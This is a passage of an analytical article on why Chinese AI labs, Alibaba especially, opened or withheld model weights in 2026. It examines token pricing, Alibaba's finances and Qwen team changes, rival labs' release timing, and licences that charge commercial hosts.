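At the assumed $5 an hour per chip, eight chips cost $29,200 a month and sixteen cost $58,400, no matter how much they are used. The company with the $3,200 bill would have to use the model about nine times as much before renting eight chips saved it money, and that doesn't include the cost of engineers to maintain them. Almost everyone therefore pays by the token to use a model this size, whether or not its weights are public.

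A lab risks losing more income when it publishes a very large model than when it publishes a small one. Many people who download a 27-billion-parameter model run it themselves and pay nobody. A lab could not collect a fee from thousands of hobbyists, but few of them would have been big customers. Nearly everyone who uses the 2.4-trillion-parameter model pays someone, so a lab that publishes it could lose income to other companies that sell it. However, OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis together list only seven companies, including Alibaba, that sell the open Qwen3.8 model, compared with sixteen for GLM-5.2, which is less than a third of its size. A lab can negotiate more easily with so few companies, which makes the largest models the best candidates for a paid licence.

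### Does a lab have to close its models to make money?

ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese labs were closing their models because they had no other way to pay for the next ones. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had given about $15 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, and about $100 million to MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chip factories but had barely begun to support labs. ChinaTalk wrote that small open models might help a company find customers abroad but would not pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

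Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, who wrote the OpenRouter study with Frank Nagle, sees less conflict between openness and revenue. In his view, a model is one layer of a larger product, and most AI companies combine open and closed parts. A company can give away the model and charge for running it, for security or for the software around it. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Zhang interviewed, goes further and expects the developers who gather around an open model to be worth more to a company than API sales.

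ChinaTalk's argument assumes that customers will pay enough for a closed Chinese model to make up for any revenue the lab loses by not releasing it openly. Yue's argument assumes that the lab has something else to sell and that customers will buy it from the lab rather than from a competitor. This fits Alibaba, which has a cloud business, much better than it fits a start-up whose main product is its API.

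Nagle and Yue's data support ChinaTalk's argument less than they first appear to. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's closed models took in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the most successful open developer, took in $76,000. But customers often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models still got 63% to 88% less use. They suggest that habit, trust, the trouble of switching and wariness of foreign models may explain this. Withholding its weights does not give a Chinese lab an American brand or a long list of corporate clients.

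OpenRouter is also an unusual market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its buyers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch models, and that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. Those developers have since moved towards open models. The open models' share of tokens rose from about a fifth in 2025 to 69% in a more recent count by the investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Tunguz gives no matching revenue figure, so closed models may still bring in most of the money.

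Prices in April 2026 are a more direct test of what Alibaba gained by closing a model. At list price, the customer with 1 billion input and 200 million output tokens would have paid $2,860 for the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. At the prices in a table by Willison, the same usage would have cost $2,436 on the open DeepSeek V4 Pro and $10,000 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Alibaba was therefore charging only 17% more for its best model, which was closed, than DeepSeek charged for an open one.

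An open competitor can hold prices down even if nobody switches to it, because customers know that they could. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as an upper limit on what closed providers can charge for a given quality. AI Proem's industry contacts concluded that if only two labs competed, both might keep their models closed and charge more, but that with three or more, one can always publish its model to deny the others their profit, so the others cannot count on high prices for long. That weakens ChinaTalk's case, because Alibaba cannot control whether DeepSeek publishes. A lab still gains from closing because it is then the only seller of its own model, but the gain is smaller than American prices would suggest.

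Open labs can sometimes raise prices, too. Zhipu increased its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage rose by 400%, according to 虎嗅网. Demand for coding agents was growing so fast that labs could choose their customers. One of AI Proem's contacts compared the change to switching from erguotou, a cheap grain spirit, to Moutai, the liquor served at state banquets, and was content to lose customers who objected. Labs may find it harder to raise prices again once chips are plentiful and hosts have spare capacity.

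Interconnects expects businesses around open models to earn far more in total than the leading closed labs, but with the money split among many companies. That would help hosts and software firms but do little to cover a lab's training costs. Goldman Sachs described the same problem in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says* (2026). The bank said labs earned almost nothing when others hosted their weights, and might start charging cloud companies for "paid weights".

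In theory, a lab can release a model openly and still charge for its use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats a model's openness and its developer's prices as separate decisions. By August, Moonshot was asking the largest American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. For the $3,200 customer, a 30% share would bring a lab $960 a month with no chips to pay for, or 60% of the $1,600 it would keep by serving that customer itself.

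## Alibaba's finances and the reorganisation of the Qwen team

Alibaba pays for its AI work largely with cash from its Chinese shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall. By the time it launched Qwen3.6-Plus without open weights in April 2026, group profit had been far below the previous year's level for three quarters, while cloud revenue was growing faster every quarter.

### Profits, cash and cloud growth

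The figures below are in billions of yuan, with changes from a year earlier in brackets. The last row comes from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and the others from Alibaba's filings. Adjusted EBITA is profit before interest, tax and amortisation, excluding certain non-cash and one-off costs. Free cash flow is roughly the cash left from operations after investment in things like data centres.

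| Quarter | Group adjusted EBITA | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Growth in cloud revenue from outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 9.1 (-78%) | -21.8 | 39.8 (+34%) | 29% |
| October–December 2025 | 23.4 (-57%) | 11.3 | 43.3 (+36%) | 35% |
| January–March 2026 | 5.1 (-84%) | -17.3 | 41.6 (+38%) | 40% |
| April–June 2026 | 27.3 (-30%) | -44.7 | 48.4 (+45%) | 45% |
| July–September 2026 | 32.6 (+260%) | -34.5 | 61.0 (+53%) | 64% |

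From April 2026 the cloud figures include T-Head, Alibaba's chip company.

Much of the fall in profit came from spending on quick commerce, the fast delivery of meals, groceries and other goods, which Alibaba expanded from April 2025. Profit at its Chinese e-commerce unit fell 76% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 it was still down 40%, at 24.0 billion yuan. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, said on the May earnings call that the unit's profit would have been stable without the losses on quick commerce, according to a transcript published by VectorShift.

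The older shopping business was therefore still very profitable, but it was hardly growing. Merchants' payments to Alibaba, mainly for advertising and commissions, rose only 1% in the last quarter of 2025. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to weaker sales.

AI was the other large expense. Alibaba reported the Qwen lab and the consumer app under "All others", a group of businesses that lost 21.2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 3.4 billion a year earlier. Xu gave spending on AI models and the Qwen app as the main reason. The group's loss grew by 17.7 billion yuan, more than the 15.7 billion fall in Chinese e-commerce profit. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) records a company-wide operating loss of 848 million yuan. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look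 Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reports that this was the company's first operating loss since 2021.

Ding described the closed models as partly a way to counter weakness in e-commerce. By spring, AI was reducing Alibaba's profit about as much as quick commerce was, so the company also had reason to want Qwen to cover more of its own costs.

Alibaba has since begun to report its AI labs and applications separately. According to Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), they lost 13.9 billion yuan on revenue of 3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, they lost 10.5 billion on revenue of 4.4 billion. These losses probably overstate what Qwen costs the company, because Alibaba seems to count sales through Model Studio as cloud revenue.

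### The investment plan and the $100 billion target

Alibaba had already promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan, about $55 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. In May 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would probably exceed this sum because it would eventually need ten times the data-centre infrastructure it had in 2022. He also said that deploying a new server cost twice as much as a year before. Capital spending from April to September came to 118 billion yuan, or 31% of the three-year figure.

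By November Wu was more cautious. He said that export controls and other policy changes affecting computing power might lead Alibaba to reduce its long-term building targets and overall investment, 饶 reports. Wu did not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

On 19 March, two weeks before the launch of Qwen3.6-Plus, Wu had set the target of raising cloud and AI revenue from outside customers above $100 billion within five years. Caixin Global (2026) describes this as annual revenue, and Wu repeated it in November as a goal for 2030, although the wording in VectorShift's transcript of the March call could mean a five-year total. Outside customers had brought in just over 100 billion yuan in the eleven months to February, which suggests about 110 billion yuan ($16 billion) for the full year. To reach an annual $100 billion, Alibaba would have to increase that by about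 44% a year for five years. In November Wu forecast growth of 30% to 45% for 2027.

He expected the largest part of this revenue to come eventually from what the industry calls Model-as-a-Service, the sale of access to hosted models. In May he said that models and AI software were bringing in more than 8 billion yuan a year at the current rate, and he set a target of 30 billion by the end of 2026. Most of the money came from Alibaba's own models. By August the rate had passed 16 billion, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). (Statementdog's summary also gives the long-term target as 100 billion yuan instead of dollars, which must be a mistake, since Alibaba had already passed that.)

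Eight billion yuan a year was less than 5% of Alibaba's cloud revenue at the time, so even a very successful closed model could do little for the company's short-term results. The case for closing Qwen3.6-Plus depended on how large Wu expected the business to become.

In March Alibaba also raised its cloud and storage prices by as much as 34%, Ding reported. Customers who rent servers pay these increases whether they run an open model, a closed one or none, although the increases are sometimes cited alongside the closed models as signs of the same policy. In May Wu said that Alibaba had raised its token prices too, that customers had accepted this, and that many were still waiting for access because Alibaba could not meet demand. Scarce chips and expensive servers probably explain much of both increases.

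Asked in May about cloud margins, Wu said the main objectives were growth, token use and market share, and that margin was "still secondary". Alibaba wanted revenue first and expected margins to improve later, as it sold more model access and used more of its own chips. The phrase "focus on profit" in the headline of Ding's article is therefore slightly misleading.

### Competition in the Chinese cloud market

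Alibaba was keeping its lead in the cloud market when it closed Qwen3.6-Plus. The research firm Omdia, which Alibaba quotes in its filings, put Alibaba's share of China's AI cloud market at 35.8% in the first half of 2025 and 38.1% for the whole year, so its second-half share must have been higher still. Huawei's cloud revenue from outside customers fell 3.5% in 2025, to 32.2 billion yuan, according to CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate*, even though the market was growing.

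ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops its own models and sells access to them through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, so it competes directly for the revenue that Wu wants most. Alibaba quotes only its own share from Omdia, which shows that it was gaining on the market as a whole but not whether it was gaining on ByteDance. Revenue shares can also understate how many customers a rival is winning with very low prices. Competition from ByteDance may have made Alibaba more eager to sell its own models, but on the March and May calls Wu said nothing that connects it to the decision to withhold weights.

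### Lin Junyang's resignation and the new structure

Shortly after midnight in Beijing on 4 March 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, announced on X that he was stepping down. He had been central to Qwen's open-weight releases since 2024, Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, wrote that day. Willison quotes a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which names three colleagues who also left:

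- **Binyuan Hui**, who led the Qwen-Coder programming models
- **Bowen Yu**, who led post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant
- **Kaixin Li**, a core contributor to Qwen3.5 and to the vision and coding models

Many younger researchers resigned on the same day, according to 36Kr. Wu spoke to the staff at an emergency meeting that afternoon. About an hour after it began, Lin posted a message telling the team to carry on as planned, without saying whether he would return.

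The reason Lin left is much less certain. Willison thought the trigger was a reorganisation that put a researcher hired from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but added that he had not confirmed this. Caixin Global's timeline of the period attributes the departures to "restructuring" in a single line. Team members told 36Kr that Qwen had far fewer resources than its competitors. This may have been a grievance, but they said it to praise Lin's leadership, not to explain his departure. Neither of the posts by Lin that Willison quotes gives a reason or mentions open models. There is no evidence that he resigned because Alibaba was about to close Qwen3.6-Plus.

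The best-known part of the reorganisation came after Lin resigned. On 16 March Alibaba created the Alibaba Token Hub, a business group led by Wu. It combined Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, with the model-access business, the Qwen consumer app, the Wukong agent platform and an AI innovation unit. If a reorganisation did drive Lin out, it was either an earlier change or the preparation for this one.

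Wu explained the new group to analysts three days later, in answers translated by Momentum Works (2026). He said that developers used to train models mostly on fixed collections of text, but agents improve through use, so the people building models need to work closely with those building applications. More users provide more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. His first priority was to have the most capable models.

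His argument gives Alibaba a reason to prefer that customers use these models through its own service, though he did not say that the models should be closed. Alibaba can learn from requests made through that service if its terms allow, as those of its coding subscription do, but it normally learns nothing when customers run the same model on their own machines or through another host.

Alibaba said in April that it would continue to release open models, but it did not promise to publish its flagships. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* adds that the open models would include smaller ones.

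### Wukong

Alibaba launched Wukong on 17 March, the day after it formed the Token Hub. Wukong is a platform of AI agents that do office work for companies while following each company's data-access rules. Alibaba planned to connect it gradually to its other business services, and also offered it to merchants on its shopping sites to help them run their shops.

Products like this can sell many tokens because agents call the model often. Wu told analysts that applications would become the largest distribution channel for tokens. Alibaba planned to use Qwen3.6-Plus in Wukong, and because it had not released the weights, competitors could not build an agent on the same model without buying access from Alibaba.

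Wukong did not need a closed model, however. When it launched, Alibaba's newest Plus model was still Qwen3.5-Plus, whose underlying weights anyone could download. Wukong's connections to Alibaba's shopping sites and business customers, which a competitor could not copy, probably protect the product better than a model that others may match within months.

By August Alibaba was presenting QwenWork as its main agent for companies. The company says it is closely integrated with Alibaba Cloud and the workplace app DingTalk.

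### Did the departures or the finances lead to the closed models?

Alibaba began withholding the weights of some models before the resignations. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, almost six months before Lin left. Qwen-Image-2.0 was also closed from its launch on 10 February 2026, while he was still in charge.

They could still help to explain the narrower change in April, when Alibaba stopped publishing the weights behind its Plus service. This came four weeks after the departure of Lin, the person most closely associated with open releases. But the plan may have contributed to Lin's departure, if he knew of it and disliked it, or both events may have followed from Wu's wish to bring the models closer to the company's products. The new structure did not rule out open flagships, as Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, with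 Wu still in charge.

Poor financial results do not predict well which flagship models Alibaba kept closed. It released its flagship's weights in February, after two quarters in which profit had fallen by 78% and 57%. It released Qwen3.8-Max's weights after the quarter with the largest cash outflow in the table, but kept Qwen4-Max closed in the autumn, when profits were recovering. Financial pressure may have made Alibaba more interested in charging for its models, but it does not explain why one flagship was open and the next was not.

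Alibaba's own statements show that it meant to earn money from Qwen3.6-Plus. It created the Token Hub to focus more on selling model access, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Cloud Revenue Growth Accelerates to 40% as AI Strategy Delivers* (2026), and its first-quarter filing lists Qwen3.6-Plus and Wukong as part of that strategy. But Alibaba also sold access to Qwen3.5-Plus while giving away the weights, so charging for a model does not require closing it.

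Reporters inferred that Alibaba withheld the model's weights because it wanted to sell the model. Ding quoted no one in support of this. Chang attributes a similar view to analysts cited by Bloomberg and Chinese media, although Ding's Bloomberg article cites no analysts. The closest to inside evidence is the Financial Times' unnamed source, who complained that open models did nothing for the cloud business.

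The inference is reasonable, because an exclusive model gives customers a reason to choose Alibaba's cloud. It is less clear that exclusivity improves Alibaba's margins. In August, according to Statementdog, management said that gross margins on its own and other companies' models were similar, and that a thriving open ecosystem was good for its platform. If so, Alibaba gains from a closed Qwen mainly by winning customers who would otherwise use another host, and it can also make money when customers use a competitor's open model on its cloud.

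## What Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs did

Most of the six other Chinese developers discussed here kept publishing their models after Alibaba released closed ones in April 2026, so Alibaba's own finances and reorganisation may help explain its decision. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Tencent have released the weights of their newest flagships, and MiniMax has promised to. ChinaTalk presented Alibaba's closed models as part of a broad move by Chinese labs, and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, closed since March, seemed to fit. But Z.ai published at least its next two flagships before launching GLM-5.4 for subscribers in November. ByteDance is the only one of the six that has simply kept its best general model closed.

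### Z.ai's closed agent model and open flagship

Z.ai, still widely known in China as Zhipu, launched GLM-5-Turbo on 16 March, two weeks before the first of Alibaba's closed models. The company designed it to run the agent program OpenClaw. According to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches GLM-5-Turbo model optimized for OpenClaw scenarios*, Z.ai said that general models tend to drift from their instructions, misuse tools or stall partway through a long job. It therefore trained Turbo specifically for tool use, complicated instructions and scheduled tasks. It also sold new subscriptions for people running such agents. The evidence that Turbo beat its Chinese competitors comes from ZClawBench, a test Z.ai wrote. Z.ai did not release the weights but said it would release the model's advances later.

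Around the time of Alibaba's launches, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, gave investors reason to expect more closed models. On the company's annual results call, he said customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually switching to the API, Hwang reported. Zhang added that Z.ai no longer needed open source to win recognition abroad.

His first remark supports selling hosted access more than withholding weights, since a customer who gives up on running a model at home can rent it from any host. His second remark means there is one less reason to publish weights, which isn't itself a reason to stop publishing them.

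In April Z.ai published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-5.1. Z.ai said the model could work on one task for more than eight hours and had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Turbo was also meant for long agent jobs, so Z.ai may have kept its March promise at least in part by releasing GLM-5.1.

Z.ai raised its API prices by 10% at the same time, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices*. It had already raised them by 83% in the first quarter, so if the 10% applied to those higher prices, they had doubled since the start of the year. Cached input for coding work now cost nearly as much as on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

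In April, then, Z.ai did the reverse of Alibaba: it published its flagship and kept a specialised model closed.

### Why Z.ai could afford to publish

Z.ai needed money far more urgently than Alibaba. Its 2025 revenue more than doubled to 724 million yuan ($106 million), but it lost 4.72 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue. Research and development alone cost 3.18 billion yuan. If poor financial results led labs to close their models, Z.ai should have been among the first to do so.

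For years, Z.ai earned its money by installing customised models on the servers of government bodies and companies, according to the business site KrASIA, which drew on interviews by 36Kr. This took a great deal of staff time, and one employee described attending meetings on a customer's behalf and picking up customers' children. After DeepSeek published R1, an open model, nearly 30% of Z.ai's customers switched to it, by one employee's estimate, and Z.ai offered steep discounts to keep others. Any Chinese lab that closes its models while a rival keeps its own open risks losing customers in the same way.

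In May 2025 Z.ai's leaders decided to train a single large model for reasoning, coding and agent work. Some shareholders objected to the cost. The model, GLM-4.5, became popular with programmers, and in September the company launched a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan. By April 2026 more than 242,000 developers were paying for it.

A lab can keep selling a subscription of this kind after it releases the weights. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, so hardly any programmers could run it at home. Subscribers could move to another host, but they would have to find one, change their settings and probably pay by the token.

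### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.4

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and released the weights under the MIT licence. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) stresses that there are no geographic restrictions. The timing was lucky, because Anthropic had just suspended worldwide access to its Mythos and Fable models after the American government imposed export controls (Chang, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, 2026). Z.ai's Coding Plan also cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans (Chang, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, 2026).

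GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. On Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, only three closed American models were ahead of it.

Sales rose quickly after this open release. A shareholder told 36Kr that Z.ai's annual recurring revenue, which is a month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve, was $500 million to $600 million in May. By July it had reached $1 billion, more than nine times the company's 2025 revenue. Z.ai did not comment on these figures, and recurring revenue can fall as fast as it rose. Even so, the figures suggest that a lab can sell access to its models without withholding their weights.

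KrASIA reported that Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Xiaomi and Kingsoft Cloud all promoted GLM-5.2 heavily, because cloud companies earn a share of the revenue when they sell someone else's model. An Alibaba Cloud salesperson said that by July the company was recommending GLM-5.2, a competitor's open model, directly to customers.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more gradually. In mid-August it offered the model to Coding Plan subscribers and promised to put the weights on Hugging Face soon, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned date of 18 August for API access, and a salesperson described customers shouting down the phone and trying to reserve computing capacity in advance. On 27 August Z.ai released a smaller version with its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash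 and releases model weights* (2026). KrASIA ranks the full GLM-5.3 joint first among open-source models as of that day, although models are sometimes called open-source because the developer has promised to release the weights, as later happened with MiniMax M4.

Z.ai added GLM-5.4 to the Coding Plan's menu on 23 November. The model can read images and has a context window of a million tokens. At that point Z.ai had not published a parameter count or test results, and TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) mentions no plan to release the weights. Z.ai may be repeating what it did with GLM-5.3, which it offered to subscribers first and released for download later, so it is too early to count GLM-5.4 as either a closed flagship or an open one.

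### Moonshot

On 20 April, Moonshot reportedly released Kimi K2.6 openly, while Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a model of the same generation, as a hosted service.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, about eleven days after launch, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Moonshot earns its money from subscriptions and its API, and other companies hosting the model could compete with both. But it had little business to lose to them, because a shortage of computing capacity had made it turn away new subscribers.

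Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. On its product site, Kimi, Moonshot calls it the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's data before releasing the weights. A lab has to take such precautions before release because it cannot police downloaded copies. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

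### DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters, in late April and has kept its models open-weight since. On 31 July it moved V4-Flash, the smaller version, from preview to official release on its API and said the official V4-Pro would come soon, according to *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026). In September it released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists another open update in October.

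DeepSeek sells API access at prices that few hosts can beat. Outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.003 per million cached tokens (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Peak prices are twice as high. The cached price matters most for coding agents. If every repeated token is cached, the 20-call coding task in the earlier example costs about 8 cents with Qwen3.6-Plus and about 1.5 cents with V4.1-Flash.

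Franzen describes a DeepSeek architecture designed to make it cheaper to read long texts repeatedly. Other hosts get the architecture when they download the weights, but they also need software and hardware that use it as well as DeepSeek's do. DeepSeek can therefore publish its models and still expect many customers to buy from it.

Despite DeepSeek's openness, the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October that restricts the company and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert.

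### MiniMax

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, a day after Z.ai. Its strongest businesses were consumer products, and a researcher who helped train its M3 model told 36Kr that this had held the model back. Managers wanted better coding and agent work but would not give up on making the model emotionally perceptive, so no single ability stood out. At the end of June MiniMax disbanded the entertainment group within its post-training team and moved people to reasoning and office tasks.

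On 23 October, MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, a 428-billion-parameter model, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). Its flagship, M4, came out on 3 December with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token. M4 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro and up from 19 for M3.

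MiniMax has not yet released the weights of M4. It plans to publish them after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, but it has not named a date or licence, according to the software directory TrustList's *MiniMax M4*. The company reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and will give a separate "Cyber" edition only to approved research institutions, so that edition will stay closed even if MiniMax publishes the public version's weights.

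In its launch post, MiniMax ranks M4 at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. IT之家 reports in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) that Artificial Analysis lists the model as closed for now. The closed label is accurate until someone outside MiniMax can download the model's files.

Much of the launch post is about the chip shortage. Normally a server keeps an agent's working memory in the fast, scarce memory next to the processor. MiniMax designed M4 to read only selected blocks of earlier text, and moved most of the working memory to ordinary storage drives. While the processor works on one layer of the network, the system predicts which blocks the next layer will need and fetches them. MiniMax reports that M4 needs a quarter as much of this memory per token as its previous design.

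By MiniMax's figures, M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip handled three times as much work as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's far more powerful GB300 at the same output speed. The comparison involves different models as well as different chips, and MiniMax took the Kimi figure from another company's tests. It still suggests why MiniMax might not fear competing hosts. The storage system is separate from the weights, and a host without a similar one would have higher costs.

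### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance launched Seed 2.1 on 23 June in its Doubao assistant, its TRAE coding tool and the Volcano Engine API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). It did not release the weights. ByteDance has published many other models on Hugging Face, so, like Alibaba in April, it has open models alongside a closed flagship.

It also has the most hosted business to protect. Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the Chinese market for model access through public clouds, and customers used 180 trillion tokens a day, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026). Omdia's figures for Alibaba use a different measure, so both companies can claim to lead. At 3 yuan per million tokens, the input price of the cheaper Seed 2.1 Turbo, Volcano Engine's usage would bring in about 197 billion yuan a year, more than Alibaba's entire cloud business was earning. Most of those tokens must therefore have been cheaper,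 cached or free.

The stronger Seed 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026). A customer using 1 billion input and 200 million output tokens a month would pay 12,000 yuan, or about $1,800. At their developers' own prices, the same usage would cost $2,280 on GLM-5.2 and $6,000 on Kimi K3, which are both open models. The comparison is rough because ByteDance's price is for China and the other two are for customers abroad, but a closed Chinese model is clearly not always more expensive than an open one.

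Tencent, the owner of WeChat, was more open with its models than either of the other two internet giants. Tencent (2026) released Hy4 preview and its weights on 28 August. It launched the finished Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, on 4 November and published the weights under Apache 2.0 on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). It published the weights of the smaller Hy4 flash only two days after launch (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment*, 2026).

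Tencent runs its models in its own products, including the Yuanbao assistant and the WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy tools. Tencent said Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. Traffic from its own apps stays with Tencent even if other companies host the model, so Tencent probably loses less by giving the weights away than ByteDance would.

### Selling first and publishing later

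Several of these labs now leave a gap between launching a flagship model and releasing its weights. The gap was about eleven days for Kimi K3, up to thirteen for K3.1 Pro and sixteen for Hy4. Z.ai sold GLM-5.3 and MiniMax sold M4 with only a promise to release the weights. During the gap, the developer controls who can sell the model.

A few weeks can be very valuable because labs replace their flagships so quickly. GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's newest flagship for about two months. For a model replaced that soon, a sixteen-day delay would cover about a quarter of its time as the newest flagship, including the days when interest is greatest.

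Exclusive sales are probably not the labs' only reason for waiting. Moonshot had little to gain from exclusivity when it had no spare capacity, and MiniMax attributes its delay to safety tests. These tests have a clear purpose now that the models can find serious software flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 projects.

### What separates the open labs from the closed ones

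| Lab | Flagship in April 2026 | Later flagship | Weights of the later flagship | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 (open) | GLM-5.4, 23 November | None at launch | Coding subscriptions, API, custom installations |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | Published by 5 November | Subscriptions, API |
| DeepSeek | V4 (open) | V4.1-Flash, September | Published at launch | API |
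| MiniMax | M2.7 | M4, 3 December | Promised, no date | Consumer apps, API |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 (closed) | Seed 2.1, 23 June | None | Advertising and shopping in its apps |
| Tencent | – | Hy4, 4 November | Published 20 November | Games, advertising, payments |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Plus (closed) | Qwen4-Max, November | None | Online shopping, cloud |

Owning a large cloud comes closest to explaining which labs closed their flagship models. ByteDance and Alibaba can reach customers through their own clouds, so they can do without the attention and extra capacity that outside hosts provide. The four smaller labs don't have large clouds. But Tencent does, and it still published Hy4 under one of the most permissive licences available. A large cloud lets a company close its flagship, but whether it does seems to depend on how much paid model traffic it could lose.

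Moonshot and MiniMax were short of computing power, but so was Alibaba when it rationed its coding subscriptions, so chip shortages do not divide the labs in the same way. A shortage makes outside hosts less of a threat, but it can also make a lab want to earn more from each chip it has.

A stock listing explains even less. Z.ai's shares rose by about 32% on the first trading day after it released GLM-5.2, an open model. MiniMax's rose by as much as 48% after it launched M4, whose weights it had promised but not yet released, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). Investors seem to have rewarded strong models in both cases, and neither company had to give up open releases to please them.

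Yang Zhilin's old argument that labs should publish their models while they are behind and close them once they lead also fits the facts poorly if leading means having the best technology. On a test of work with whole code repositories, M4 scored 33%, GLM-5.4 28%, Qwen4-Max 26% and the open Kimi K3.1 Pro 25%. Alibaba was withholding a model that scored only one point higher than one anyone could download. Yang's argument works better if leading means having the most paying customers, as ByteDance does. But it still doesn't explain why Alibaba changed course during 2026, because Alibaba's cloud business was much the same when it published Qwen3.8-Max in August as when it withheld Qwen4-Max three months later.

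## Licences that charge for downloadable models

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that lets almost anyone use them for free but requires large companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot first. Alibaba put similar terms on Qwen3.8-Max in August. Outsiders can still download, study and adapt these models, but the lab asks for a share of what other companies earn by hosting them.

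### What the licences require

The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 and likewise requires users to pass on its notice. DeepSeek released its V4-Flash weights under the MIT licence at the end of July, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*.

Moonshot began adding conditions in 2025. The licence for Kimi K2, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, is the MIT licence with one extra requirement. A product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name. The columnist 王 (2026) writes in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* that Kimi K2.5 has the same thresholds.

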